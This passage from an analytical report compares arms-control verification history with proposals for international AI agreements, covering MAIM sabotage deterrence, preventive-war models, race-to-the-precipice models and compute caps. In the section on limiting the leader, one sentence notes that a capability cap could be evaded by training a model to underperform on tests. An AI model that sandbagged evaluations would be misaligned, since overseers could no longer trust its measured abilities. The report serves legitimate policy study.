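Soviet politics had also changed. After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, the political leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and disorder. When the Politburo discussed inspections of Soviet troops in Europe, the head of the General Staff objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", and the politicians overruled him. Vaynman has since argued in a 2026 book that changes of leadership and other domestic upheavals can make arms control possible, according to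 New Books Network's summary, *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

The inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled in the treaty. Russia later developed a cruise missile, the 9M729, which the United States said could fly farther than 500 kilometres. The United States detected the missile through its own intelligence and publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014, but Russia denied the accusation. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. It also complained that China, which had never joined, had built large numbers of similar missiles.

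Baker found that the strongest verification systems for American and Russian missiles had no known major failures and detected every known attempt at a serious violation. That record cannot include cheating that nobody discovered. Detecting a violation also does not always end it, and five years of accusations did not make Russia give up the disputed missile. Inspections can stop when relations worsen. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its participation in the transparency measures of New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, a year after it invaded Ukraine.

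### Germs that nobody checked

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, making or keeping germs and toxins as weapons. The United States had given up its programme in 1969. Germs work slowly and can infect the attacker's own troops, and a country with nuclear weapons hardly needed germs to deter anyone. Harack and colleagues cite a remark attributed to President Richard Nixon: "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." The United States and Britain also considered biological weapons less useful than chemical ones. They gave up little by accepting a ban, and it might stop poorer countries from acquiring a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

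The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Checking would have been difficult anyway, because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it. The scale of the programme became clear only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Some former officials said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and the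 convention gave them no way to check.

The great powers had expected cheating to pose little threat to them, and they were right in the narrow sense that, as far as anyone knows, the Soviet germs never gave Moscow an advantage over its nuclear-armed opponents. But they had thought mainly about deliberate attacks. The accidental leak at Sverdlovsk killed Soviet citizens, and a leak of a more contagious germ could have killed people in many countries.

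By the early 1980s, new technology had also made it riskier to do without inspectors, which had seemed safe when governments began to sign the convention in 1972. In 1973, scientists showed how to move genes from one organism into another, and the Soviet programme later used genetic engineering to try to make germs more dangerous.

The National Institute for Public Policy doubts that opponents with hostile aims will limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. The Soviet biological weapons programme supports this view, but the same government destroyed its SS-20 missiles while American inspectors watched. The United States has also resisted checks on biological research. In 2001 it rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect its research on defences against germs.

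### Two decades of argument over chemical weapons

Armies used poison gas on a vast scale in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons, which victims could at least report, but let governments keep their stocks. Both superpowers kept tens of thousands of tonnes during the Cold War. Diplomats began to discuss a complete ban in the late 1960s. They finished the biological weapons convention first, and the chemical one was not ready until 1993.

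Much of the delay came from disputes over inspection. The Soviet Union accepted inspections in principle but wanted each country to be free to refuse them. In 1984 the Pentagon's civilian leadership supported unimpeded access to all military and government sites. The US intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department objected that the United States should not propose what it could not accept itself. When Moscow agreed to compulsory inspections in 1987, Western governments had to consider seriously what Soviet inspectors might see.

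Iraq's use of gas against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians showed that chemical weapons were spreading. The end of the Cold War then made both superpowers more willing to give up their own stocks.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members declare their chemical weapons and many of their civilian chemical plants. Inspectors from an international organisation in The Hague watch the destruction of the weapons and visit the plants. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country. That country cannot refuse, but it can remove secret papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit inspectors to a few rooms that they choose at random. The chemical industry had pressed for limits on inspections to protect its trade secrets.

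By July 2023 inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention had confirmed the destruction of all the weapons members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Undeclared weapons were harder to deal with. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had carried out further chemical attacks. In the convention's first 25 years no member demanded a challenge inspection of another. The threat of one may have discouraged some cheating, but a government that makes an accusation risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, which makes the threat less believable.

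### When watching is enough

The four treaties fit Coe and Vaynman's theory fairly well. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of its output, though rivals could often get the same political result more cheaply by agreeing to arm less. Coe and Vaynman use a model to work out when such a deal would hold.

One state might secretly arm, and the other watches it. In each round, secret arming costs k and has a chance s of producing the new weapon. If it has not yet succeeded, the other state detects it with probability p. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than if it were caught and the deal collapsed. S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, and the watching state can offer up to all of it as a reward for compliance. With d again as the weight of the next round, a deal can hold if

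d[s + p(1 − s)]S ≥ dsG − k.

The left side is the reward the cheater would lose, multiplied by the chance that the other state detects the cheating or the finished weapon reveals it. The right side is the cheater's expected gain from one round of secret arming.

Suppose d is 0.9, S is 2, G is 5 and k is 0.05. If the weapon has a 10 per cent chance of success per round, a detection chance of about 14 per cent is enough. If the chance of success is 30 per cent, the detection chance must be about 60 per cent. Weapons that take a long time to build, such as battleships, are therefore much easier to limit than weapons a country can produce quickly.

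An arms treaty needs no inspectors if spies and satellites can detect violations well enough. Otherwise, a treaty may be impossible, because inspections that make a state's arms more transparent can also make the state less secure. Suppose a lasting treaty is worth 10 to two states together. If one could get 6 by using the inspectors' discoveries in a war, and the other could get 5 by expelling the inspectors and arming openly, no division of the 10 will satisfy both, since they need at least 11 in total.

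In the model, if inspectors learn nothing useful beyond whether the other side is complying, some deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. This assumes that a state can respond to cheating as quickly under a deal as without one. A state that had paused its own AI programme might not be able to, because it would have to restart from further behind.

The best evidence for the theory comes from the years between the world wars, when the same governments that limited battleships failed to limit armies and air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers, and countries with conscription could quickly expand their armies, so any limits would have needed inspectors. Inspectors had worked well in Germany after its defeat. But Britain did not want them at home, because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. One minister worried about exposing the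 "bareness of the cupboard", which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it. The Americans feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

Coe and Vaynman also studied Iraq and the Cold War. The arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That shows how important the cases were, but the tradeoff between transparency and security did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Some of the states may not have wanted limits on any terms they could realistically have got. Japan left the naval treaties because it no longer accepted the ratio, even though its rivals' compliance was easy to see.

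### Weapons that look like civilian goods

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe ask why some technologies with both civilian and military uses are easier to limit than others. They look at how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart, which determines how much monitoring a treaty needs. They also look at how widely armies and companies use the technology, because inspectors examining a widely used technology may learn about much more than the treaty covers.

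| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties with various checks | Warships, aircraft and tanks: treaties that rely on intelligence or limited inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones and satellites: no treaties limiting the weapons |

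Chemical weapons fall between two groups because only specialised military units handled them, but the civilian chemical industry is widespread. As biotechnology spread after 1953, it moved into the last group, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". The only agreement they found in that group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

They graded 24 technologies in 29 periods. The outcome strongly supports their theory in 23 periods, moderately supports it in one, and is neutral in five. However, they graded both the technologies and the outcomes themselves. They also count the absence of a treaty on motor vehicles as strong support, although their summary mentions no attempt to negotiate one.

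Their more detailed histories are more convincing, because they show what happened when a technology changed. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for its space programme. By the early 1970s military missiles sat in underground silos, while larger space rockets took off from well-known sites. The 1972 SALT I agreement limited missile launchers without using inspectors. Coe and Vaynman give most of the credit to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe emphasise that the missiles had become easier to recognise. The two changes came at about the same time and probably reinforced each other.

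In 1967 governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit without creating an inspection system, because American intelligence was confident it could tell a Soviet bomb from a scientific satellite. Anti-satellite weapons were harder to tell from civilian spacecraft. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States called a civilian vehicle. Three rounds of talks on these weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

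### Where AI fits

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone because military and civilian AI systems will look alike from outside, and governments will not let rivals examine software that many of their companies and weapons depend on. The argument is strong for AI weapons, for the reasons Harack and colleagues give, but weaker for AI as a whole. Much of AI belongs in categories that Vaynman and Volpe left out of their 29 cases, namely components such as microprocessors and technologies that merely improve other weapons.

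It also matters which part of AI a treaty limits. SALT I limited silos and submarines partly because satellites could see them but could not count the missiles. An AI treaty could similarly limit the number or size of large data centres, even if the parties were more worried about the models trained inside. Like battleships, these data centres are expensive and hard to hide. But as the *Yamato* showed, a visible object can be more powerful than it looks, and one data centre can hold much better chips than another of the same size. More efficient training methods and small hidden sites would further weaken such a limit.

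Rivals may also have less time to respond when a state leaves an AI agreement. Japan gave two years' notice, which was less time than it needed to build a new battleship, so its rivals could start building before its first ship was ready. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. A state that had secretly prepared the site and stored the chips could be ready much sooner.

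States have accepted a treaty without inspectors when they thought cheating would do them little harm, as with biological weapons in the 1970s. They might accept a similar promise not to use AI-made videos in propaganda against each other, because a violation would be annoying but not dangerous. Few governments would be as relaxed about cheating on a limit on frontier AI if they thought the technology could decide a war. Even a limit that seems unimportant today could become important within a year or two, since AI is changing faster than biology was then.

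A treaty that limits what happens inside data centres would need something closer to the scanner at Votkinsk, which let inspectors check one fact and revealed little else. Harack and colleagues propose computing fingerprints for the same purpose. They also advise governments to keep AI data centres away from advanced military equipment, so that later inspectors would see fewer secrets. This would be easy for data centres not yet built. For an existing one inside a military base, the parties might have to accept a gap in inspections, as the parties to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did. That deal provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but little access to military bases, where inspectors might have learned where to aim an attack.

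The United States and China would probably disagree about how much inspection they need. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to monitor from outside. During the Cold War the United States usually asked for more inspections than the Soviet Union did, partly because Soviet spies could learn a lot from American newspapers. Chinese analysts can likewise read about many American data centres in company announcements and planning documents, while Americans can learn less about Chinese ones. A neutral inspectorate could help if both countries trusted it. But American intelligence reportedly used the UN inspections in Iraq to contact Saddam Hussein's opponents, and China would want strong protection against anything similar.

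Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess. Two countries could agree, for example, not to use AI to attack each other's power grids. Neither would have to open its data centres to inspectors, although the victim of an attack would still have to establish who was behind it. But a state could respond only after the damage was done. That may be acceptable for a day-long blackout but not for a violation that decides a war.

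## The fear of war over a lead in AI

A government that expects to lose a future war because of its rival's AI has a reason to fight now, while it still has a chance of winning. It may also tire of paying for an arms race with no end in sight. Harack and colleagues think either motive could turn competition over AI into war.

### When peace costs more than war

War is puzzling if leaders are rational, because two governments could agree on roughly the division that a war would produce and avoid the losses from fighting. But peace also costs money, since each side has to keep an army to deter the other. *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (Powell, 1993) models two states that repeatedly divide their resources between weapons and everything else, and finds conditions under which neither attacks. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows why a state may still choose war: it may rather fight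 once to remove the threat than keep paying for deterrence for ever.

Suppose two equal states together produce 100 a year, and each spends 8 on its armed forces. That leaves 84 for everything else. A war would permanently destroy a tenth of what they produce, but the winner would take the remaining 90 and no longer need an army. At even odds, each state can expect 45 a year from war. No division of 84 gives both that much, so at least one prefers to fight. If the war would destroy a fifth instead, each could expect only 40 from it, and they could keep the peace.

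In 1953, President Eisenhower thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he wrote to his secretary of state that the endless cost of doing so might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. The United States paid the cost and did not attack. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, uses the same theory to argue that the Iraq War of 2003 arose from the expense of maintaining the balance of power between the United States and Iraq. In this theory, governments act on the costs they expect, and they can be badly wrong. The Iraq War cost far more than American officials had predicted.

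Military spending on AI is still too small to have this effect. It is hard to measure, because governments often include AI in their budgets for aircraft, ships and intelligence. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for the 2026 fiscal year, most of it for drones, out of a defence budget of about $1 trillion. China publishes no comparable figure. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at 0.4 per cent of American output. The same share today would be about $120 billion.

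Companies invest far more in AI than armies do. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI. But most of this spending doesn't count as a cost of peace, because the companies expect customers to pay for it and would want most of the data centres even if the United States and China were not rivals.

The cost of arming is therefore a weak reason for war between the leading AI powers. If each spent 3 per cent of its output on arms, and neither gained by striking first, war would be worthwhile only if it destroyed less than 3 per cent of their combined output. Two nuclear powers could hardly expect so little damage. An agreement to limit military AI could still save money, as the limits on battleships did, but the savings would be hard to secure if an army could move its AI work into a company's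 data centre.

### Fear of a worse peace

Preventive war is the more serious danger. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats it as a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but one side cannot bind itself to keep it. A state that is growing stronger might sincerely want to promise its rival good terms, but once it is stronger it will be able to demand terms better for itself, and no court can stop it. The declining rival attacks to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be invaded.

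German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power in this way. A stronger Russia could have pressed harder in the Balkans, threatening the stability of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doubts that this fear produced the war by itself, since the Germans seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, but the fear made them more willing to risk war.

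Scholars disagree about how common preventive wars are. Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war, but also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that preventive motives are rarely enough on their own. In the nuclear age, great powers have considered attacking a rising rival more often than they have attacked one. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

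AI worries strategists because a lead might grow very quickly. A state with better AI could use it to develop still better AI, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that countries behind it might be practically unable to catch up while this growth continued. Harack and colleagues cite a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, who thought some states might find the arrival of AI threatening enough to "demand a nuclear response".

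### A prize divided ten times

A small example shows how an agreement could prevent such a war. In each of ten periods, states A and B divide a prize worth 1, such as influence over a region they both care about. Each time, A proposes a division, and B either accepts it or fights. If B fights now, it has a 0.5 chance of winning all ten prizes, and the war reduces its payoff by 1 in total. Fighting now is therefore worth 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4 to B.

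Suppose A is about to develop AI that will raise its chance of winning a war to 0.9 from the second period. A war at that point would be worth 9 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.1 to B, so B would rather accept nothing than fight. A can still offer B the whole of the first prize, but it cannot credibly promise to share the other nine. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to B, so B attacks in the first period.

Both sides would have done better with a promise they could trust. If they split every prize equally, each would get 5. War gives B only 4, and A also gets 4 if A also loses 1 by fighting.

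Now suppose an agreement keeps A's chance of winning at some level p, and B can check this. From the second period, war would be worth 9(1 − p) − 1 to B, so A would have to give B at least that much to keep the peace. The first prize brings B's total to 9(1 − p). If p is at most 5/9, or about 0.56, this total is at least 4 and B has no reason to attack.

A also benefits from the limit. At 5/9 it ends up with prizes worth 6, compared with 4 from the war. Fearon makes the same point about his own model, where a rising state can gain by limiting its new strength because doing so may save it from an attack. Harack and colleagues quote a similar remark made in 1960 by the economist Thomas Schelling, who thought a country about to gain an overwhelming surprise weapon might have reason to give it up, if it could find a way.

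With the limit at exactly 5/9, however, B would prefer war if it saw even a small chance that A was cheating. A stricter limit would let B tolerate some risk of cheating, so the limit has to be tighter when inspections are weaker. If the agreement kept A's chance of winning at 0.5, peace would be worth up to 4.5 to B if A complied, and 1 if A secretly broke the limit and succeeded. B would then keep the peace as long as it put the chance of successful cheating below 1 in 7.

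The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If A's chance rose by only 0.05 a period, it would still reach 0.9 by the ninth period, but A could offer B enough of each prize to make waiting worthwhile, and they would not need an agreement. If the chance rose by 0.1 a period, B would attack at the start.

Powell found the same pattern in a more general model. In it, war breaks out when power shifts in a single period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. Between very patient states, if war would destroy a fifth of everything they could divide, one attacks when the other's chance of winning is about to jump by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, no jump is large enough. This is reassuring for two countries with large nuclear arsenals, unless one of them expects AI to neutralise its arsenal, or thinks it can stop the other's AI programme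 with action far short of full war.

Three of the model's assumptions are questionable. First, it treats war as final. Leventoğlu and Slantchev object in *The Armed Peace* that such a theory does not explain how fighting solves the problem that caused it. If B bombed A's data centres, A would still have its engineers and could rebuild, and B would soon face the same choice again. Second, the model treats each country as a single decision-maker, but Powell shows that leaders may choose a war that makes their country poorer if winning it would help them stay in power. Third, the model assumes that B knows exactly how strong A will become, but no government knows how strong AI will make a rival.

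### What a limit on the leader would mean

States would have to limit something they can count, because no inspector can measure a country's chance of winning a war. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests several ways to keep a balance of power, such as capping the compute used to train a model or the total number of AI chips in each state's data centres. States could check a cap on chips by tracking the chip supply, without special equipment in the chips. But A's researchers would keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware, and A could use its existing AI to help them, so a limit that kept A's chance of winning below 5/9 this year might not do so next year.

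A cap on what models can do would deal with this better, but a developer could evade it by training a model to perform badly in the tests. A could also share its best models with B, which would strengthen B rather than holding A back. Fearon describes a similar, older practice in Europe, where a power that gained territory was sometimes expected to let others make gains of their own, so that they had less reason to attack it.

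Leading countries would probably prefer to keep their lead and promise not to abuse it. They might agree, for instance, not to develop anything that could disable another country's nuclear weapons. A country that was behind would have good reason to reject such a promise. Some dangerous technologies may be ones nobody has thought of yet, and checking for them could mean monitoring most of the leader's research. By the time one appeared, a country that had accepted the promise might be too weak to insist on new terms. It would do better to bargain early, while it could still make credible threats.

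### Sabotage instead of a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, prefer to rely on that threat directly. They argue that a state that tries to build superintelligence first endangers its rivals, because it may be able to dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project, first by secretly interfering with the model's training, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing the data centre.

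If every state expects this response, none will try. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear attacks during the Cold War. They think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the situation among the leading AI powers. For example, Chinese satellites could see an American crash programme in a desert compound, which would be open to attack, and China would be unlikely to wait for the programme to finish.

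Some critics dismiss a voluntary halt to AI development because armies want the capabilities it would forbid and, without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They think even a treaty would fail without the threat of force behind it. Some later proposals for treaties on superintelligence include plans for verification and enforcement, so this criticism applies less to them.

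In the ten-period example, B can hold A back by sabotaging its machines, without having to trust A and with much smaller losses than a war would bring. This is the main attraction of MAIM, because it addresses the commitment problem directly.

Deterrence by sabotage works only if B can act in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that its stability depends on how well countries can see each other's progress, how well they can sabotage it, and how long a dangerous project takes. Suppose B has a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering a secret project, needs three months to prepare its sabotage, and succeeds four times out of five. If the project takes a year, B must discover it within nine months and has about a 49 per cent chance of stopping it. If the project takes six months, the chance falls to about 22 per cent. Faster AI research would therefore weaken deterrence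 at a time when the danger was increasing.

A further difficulty is that poor security at AI companies lets rival governments spy on them and see that nothing alarming is going on, but also makes it easier for terrorists and other thieves to steal the models. Hendrycks and colleagues want strong protection against such theft, but the better it works, the less rival governments will be able to see and sabotage.

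*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence could prevent a race, but warns that the situation would become dangerously unstable if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, because missile strikes would be the only threat left. A government might then have to choose between letting its rival win and bombing the territory of a nuclear power.

Mistakes are also easier to make under MAIM than under nuclear deterrence. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a company training a large model for its customers may look, from outside, much like a government trying to build superintelligence. Under mutual assured destruction, a country retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM it has to strike before the danger is certain. It may therefore hit a harmless project, whose owner will see the strike as unprovoked.

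*Superintelligence Strategy* partly answers these objections. It recommends that governments tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities, and let outsiders see more of what happens inside them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that the responses should increase in small steps and that there should be clear ways to calm a crisis. These measures would make escalation less likely. But a government that lets its rival look into its data centres has accepted a form of verification, and rivals that can agree on what counts as a dangerous project have settled one of the hardest parts of a treaty.

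For this reason the choice between a treaty and sabotage is less stark than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. The threat of sabotage could help to enforce an agreement, since a state that broke it could expect to be sabotaged. Inspections could show a nervous rival that it had no need to attack. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a milder threat, in which each group of countries could switch off much of the others' AI hardware by withholding a licence, without using missiles. A country could, however, abuse such a switch.

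### Would a lead in AI be decisive?

All of this assumes that AI could cause a large, sudden shift in military power. The most extreme case is what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "strategic monopoly", in which one state no longer has to fear its rivals' nuclear weapons. They imagine AI that finds every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or a defence that shoots down any missiles that are left.

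That is a very demanding standard. If a country has 300 nuclear warheads and a surprise attack destroys 99 per cent of them, the remaining three could still destroy three cities. The attacker would also have to be confident of success without ever having tried the attack. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves note that the American attempt to build a shield against Soviet missiles, begun in the 1980s, failed despite heavy spending. Even if AI designs new sensors and interceptors quickly, they take time to build, and rivals might notice the factories.

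A smaller advantage could still be frightening. An AI-designed cyberattack that shut down a country's power grid and communications would need no new factories. AI could also increase the advantage of striking first. Fearon compares this situation to that of two gunslingers, each of whom would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose each state would win 65 per cent of the time if it attacked first and 35 per cent if the other did. By Powell's calculation, two very patient states could not count on peace even if war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake. Limits on AI development would help only partly, because the states would also need weapons and networks that could survive a surprise attack.

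Other writers expect AI to spread too slowly for any sudden shift. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that companies and public institutions need a long time to reorganise around a new technology, as factories did with electricity. If they are right about the economy, national power would change gradually, as in the version of the example where A's chance rises by 0.05 a period, and rivals could adjust through ordinary bargaining.

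This argument is weaker for military power, because a cyber unit can adopt a new tool long before the rest of the country does. It is weaker still for AI research, which could speed up without anyone outside the laboratory changing how they work. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if they sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. It is uncertain whether research can accelerate that much, since experiments also need chips and time, but slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not rule it out.

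A rival might not notice such a change until late. Satellite images can show a new data centre, but a better training method may run on chips already in place. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such hidden information adds to the risk of war, but that the commitment problem matters more.

The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 shows how secrecy can mislead a rival. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to compromise. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even, partly because Japan had much better intelligence. Japan could not explain this to the Russians, who would not have believed an unsupported claim and could have used any supporting details to prepare. A government with a secret lead in AI would face the same difficulty. It might want its rival to believe in the lead and offer concessions,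 but proving the lead could reveal how to copy or sabotage the system.

A lead in AI could also start a war even if it would never have been decisive, because governments act on what they believe. Verification would help if it showed B that A's AI was less dangerous than B feared. But it could make war more likely. Powell observes that Britain went to war in 1939 after it had become more certain of what Hitler wanted. If inspectors confirmed that A was about to pull far ahead, B would have a reason to attack at once, unless the agreement also stopped A from pulling ahead.

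## Proposals to halt or slow frontier AI

An agreement that kept one state from pulling far ahead would also slow the technology down. Many people who want a slowdown worry less about war than about AI itself. Developers might lose control of a system that pursues goals they did not intend, terrorists might use one to design a pathogen, or a hurried company might carelessly cause a disaster. Any of these could hurt people in countries that did not help build the system.

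### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

A government that halted its own companies might delay these dangers only briefly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty proposal by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months after an American pause began. The world would then face much the same danger from a Chinese system, and the United States would have given up its lead.

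*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the intensity of the rivalry. If both states have a capability of 100 and ψ is 1, each has a security of 0. If one pauses for a year while the other gains 20, the paused state's security falls to −20, however much safer its own systems have become. The formula omits accidents because the paper treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and loss of control as a later one. A government that expected an accident before defeat would have no reason to accept the formula.

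Individuals can reason the same way. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, expects AI to match his programming skills within six months to a year. In a post quoted in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, he wrote that other companies' models would end his career even if he stopped working on AI.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013; journal version 2016) worked out how much safety competitors would give up to win. In their model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its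 own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut adds a risk x of disaster. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. For two bitter rivals (e = 1) with μ = 1, safety is 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen full safety.

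The formulas for the other cases give these chances of disaster:

| Situation | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make these races more dangerous and, surprisingly, so does more knowledge. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team sets its safety at its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A bitter rival with a lead of 0.3 therefore chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because anything higher would tempt the second team to cut corners and overtake it. A leader that knows it is far ahead can choose full safety, but close races are common enough to raise the average risk. If teams know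 only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners on safety. In the last row, where enmity is mild and cutting corners helps a lot, full openness is safer than private knowledge, though the race is still safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own.

The exact percentages mean little because they depend on how the model distributes capability, but the reason a close race is dangerous holds regardless.

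### What inspectors would reveal

An inspector who reads a rival's training records to confirm that a model is within a limit may also learn how capable the model is. If the two states turn out to be equally advanced, each has a new reason to take fewer precautions if the agreement weakens. This knowledge does less harm while the agreement holds, because the agreement sets the precautions.

Inspectors would also let states see each other's precautions, which the teams in the model cannot do. Each state could then make its own restraint conditional on its rival's, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out of the most dangerous races, and warn that keeping capabilities secret can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

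A good inspection would therefore reveal a lot about precautions but little about progress. The computing fingerprints that Harack and colleagues propose might make this possible for a limit on training. It is harder to test a model's abilities without revealing progress, because the scores are what a competitor wants to know. Revealing them would do little extra harm for now, since companies already publish many of their models' scores, but the harm would grow if companies began to keep their best models secret.

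The race model assumes that a disaster is no worse than a hated rival's victory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, two states choose between pausing, which is safe, and racing towards superintelligence, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If a safe victory is worth 1, the present situation 0 and a catastrophe −C, even a state certain of winning would expect only 0.85 − 0.15C from racing, which is negative once C exceeds about 5.7.

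If both states fear catastrophe enough, they pause without needing a treaty. If neither does, they race, especially when they are about equally advanced. Between these extremes, both may be willing to pause if each trusts the other to do so, which is the trust dilemma described in *The Manhattan Trap*. Alternatively, the leader may pause while the lagging state takes the opportunity to race, a situation Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Verification can help in the trust dilemma, but it can't give a lagging state a reason to pause if that state doesn't believe in the danger.

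The 15 per cent figure is a judgment. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The survey shows how widespread the worry is but doesn't measure the risk.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues want governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until developers can do it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first governing council, which could later admit other powerful states. They would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining, and impose sanctions on those that refused.

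Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Developers would need approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations, and inspectors would check that they used only approved methods. Smaller runs would need no approval. The ban would rule out training another model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous.

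To enforce the ceiling, governments would have to find the world's AI chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, spying, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. They would also track new chips from the factory onward. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the monitored chips to tell whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Devices built into the chips might later do some of this monitoring.

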